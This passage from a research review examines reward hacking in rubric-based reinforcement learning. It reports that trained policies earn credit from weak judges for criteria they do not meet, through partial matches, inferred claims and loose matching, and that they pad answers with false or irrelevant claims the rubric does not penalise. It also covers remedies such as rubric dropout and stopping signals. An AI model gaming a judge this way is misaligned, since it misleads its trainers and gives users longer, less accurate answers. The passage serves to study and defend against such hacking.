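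The instructions for writing these rubrics list conciseness as an optional item, to be included only "if brevity is valued". Training on the resulting rewards therefore gives a policy an incentive to write long answers.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge wrongly credits its answers with meeting a criterion, or if the answers meet the criteria but get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately. They used better judges with the same rubric to find the original judge's errors, and the better judges without the rubric to find what it omits.

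They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics. The researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. The exploitation rate is

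$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Under GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that the policy's responses did not meet most of the criteria it was learning to get credit for. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These estimates are cautious because a criterion is not counted as wrongly credited if even one panel member dissents.

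The damage also appeared on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score had reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended.

The wrongly credited criteria, 53,447 in all, fall into three groups of similar size. On the ice question they might look like this:

| Kind of error | Share | Invented example |
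| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Explains density and the open lattice" is credited for density alone |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | "Says that ice is less dense" is credited because the answer says that ice floats |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | "Describes the open lattice" is credited for a mention of crystals |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes fewer errors, but the mix stays about the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent many errors of the first kind, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

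Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant known biases in a judge so that they can reproduce the hacking reliably and identify when it starts. They are also exploring the use of an AI agent to detect the onset from training logs.

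### Dropping criteria at random

Developers often choose a weak judge because it is cheaper. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains against GPT-4o-mini and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, only for periodic checks. When Qwen3-8B was trained on medical rubrics, the scores both judges gave it on HealthBench's hard questions rose at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%.

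If a judge were only too generous, its whole curve would be higher, but the other judge's curve wouldn't bend downwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument assumes Claude's own errors don't change as the policy changes.

Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every step. All answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, but no single criterion pays out every time. The scores below are Claude's, for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

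| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the policy trained with half the criteria dropped fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a far better policy (67.5) than 600 steps with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising after the peak.

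Dropping criteria at random works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicates. If two items both cover clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which improved the results further at the same dropout rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without an expensive judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it compares the policy with its own attempt to follow the rubric, so it can't be expected to detect a requirement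 that the rubric leaves out.

### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

Even a better judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

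They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training changed the ratings as follows:

| Quality | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The make-up of the rubrics suggests why. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was on checking that claims are true or that something is absent. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

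A rubric for the ice question can list density, expansion and the lattice, but not every false or irrelevant remark an answer might add about icebergs. If a policy includes ten remarks and three of them meet the criteria, the other seven don't lower its reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. The verdicts without a rubric also come from language models rather than doctors. But such models often favour long answers, and that bias can't easily explain why they preferred the shorter answers from before training. The stronger judge also reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

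The obvious remedy is to add the missing criteria. SALMON's developers did this by hand, but only after they noticed their policy praising itself and padding its answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair a rubric's defects before training begins. Programs can cover some of the missing criteria when a question has a known answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a system that worked better with answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions than with either alone.

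### Which criteria are easiest to exploit?

None of these studies compares human-written and model-written criteria by training the same policy on each with the same judge. The hacking experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues both take their training rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. HealthBench's human-written rubrics serve only as a test.

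Some indirect evidence suggests that human rubrics leave less room for omissions. Correctness and things to avoid make up 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 8.6% in the generated rubrics. The rubric gap is also evidence for this, since the policy can neglect any requirement that a generated rubric misses without being penalized. But 76.1% of HealthBench's weight still rewards answers for containing something, and the answers that met more of those criteria were again longer and made more claims. Having humans write the criteria also doesn't by itself stop the judge from misreading them.

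The comparison between fixed and changing criteria is more direct, because Yang and colleagues kept everything else the same. Training with changing criteria did better in most of their runs, though dropping half the criteria made no difference for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. Their method only changes which of the existing criteria count, so it can't penalise new bad behaviour the way a rubric that someone revises during training could. Mahmoud and colleagues name such revision as a next step.

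A judge like DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria for every judgement, which could deprive the policy of a stable target. But the judge reads the answers before writing the criteria, so a policy might learn to write answers that lead the judge to choose criteria in their favour. Writing the rubric before the answers exist prevents this.

Researchers could fairly test how the choice of rubrics affects a trained model by training three copies of one policy on the same HealthBench conversations. One copy would use the physicians' rubrics, another would use fixed model-written rubrics, and the third would use rubrics that a model rewrites at every step. Physicians could then compare the resulting answers without a rubric.
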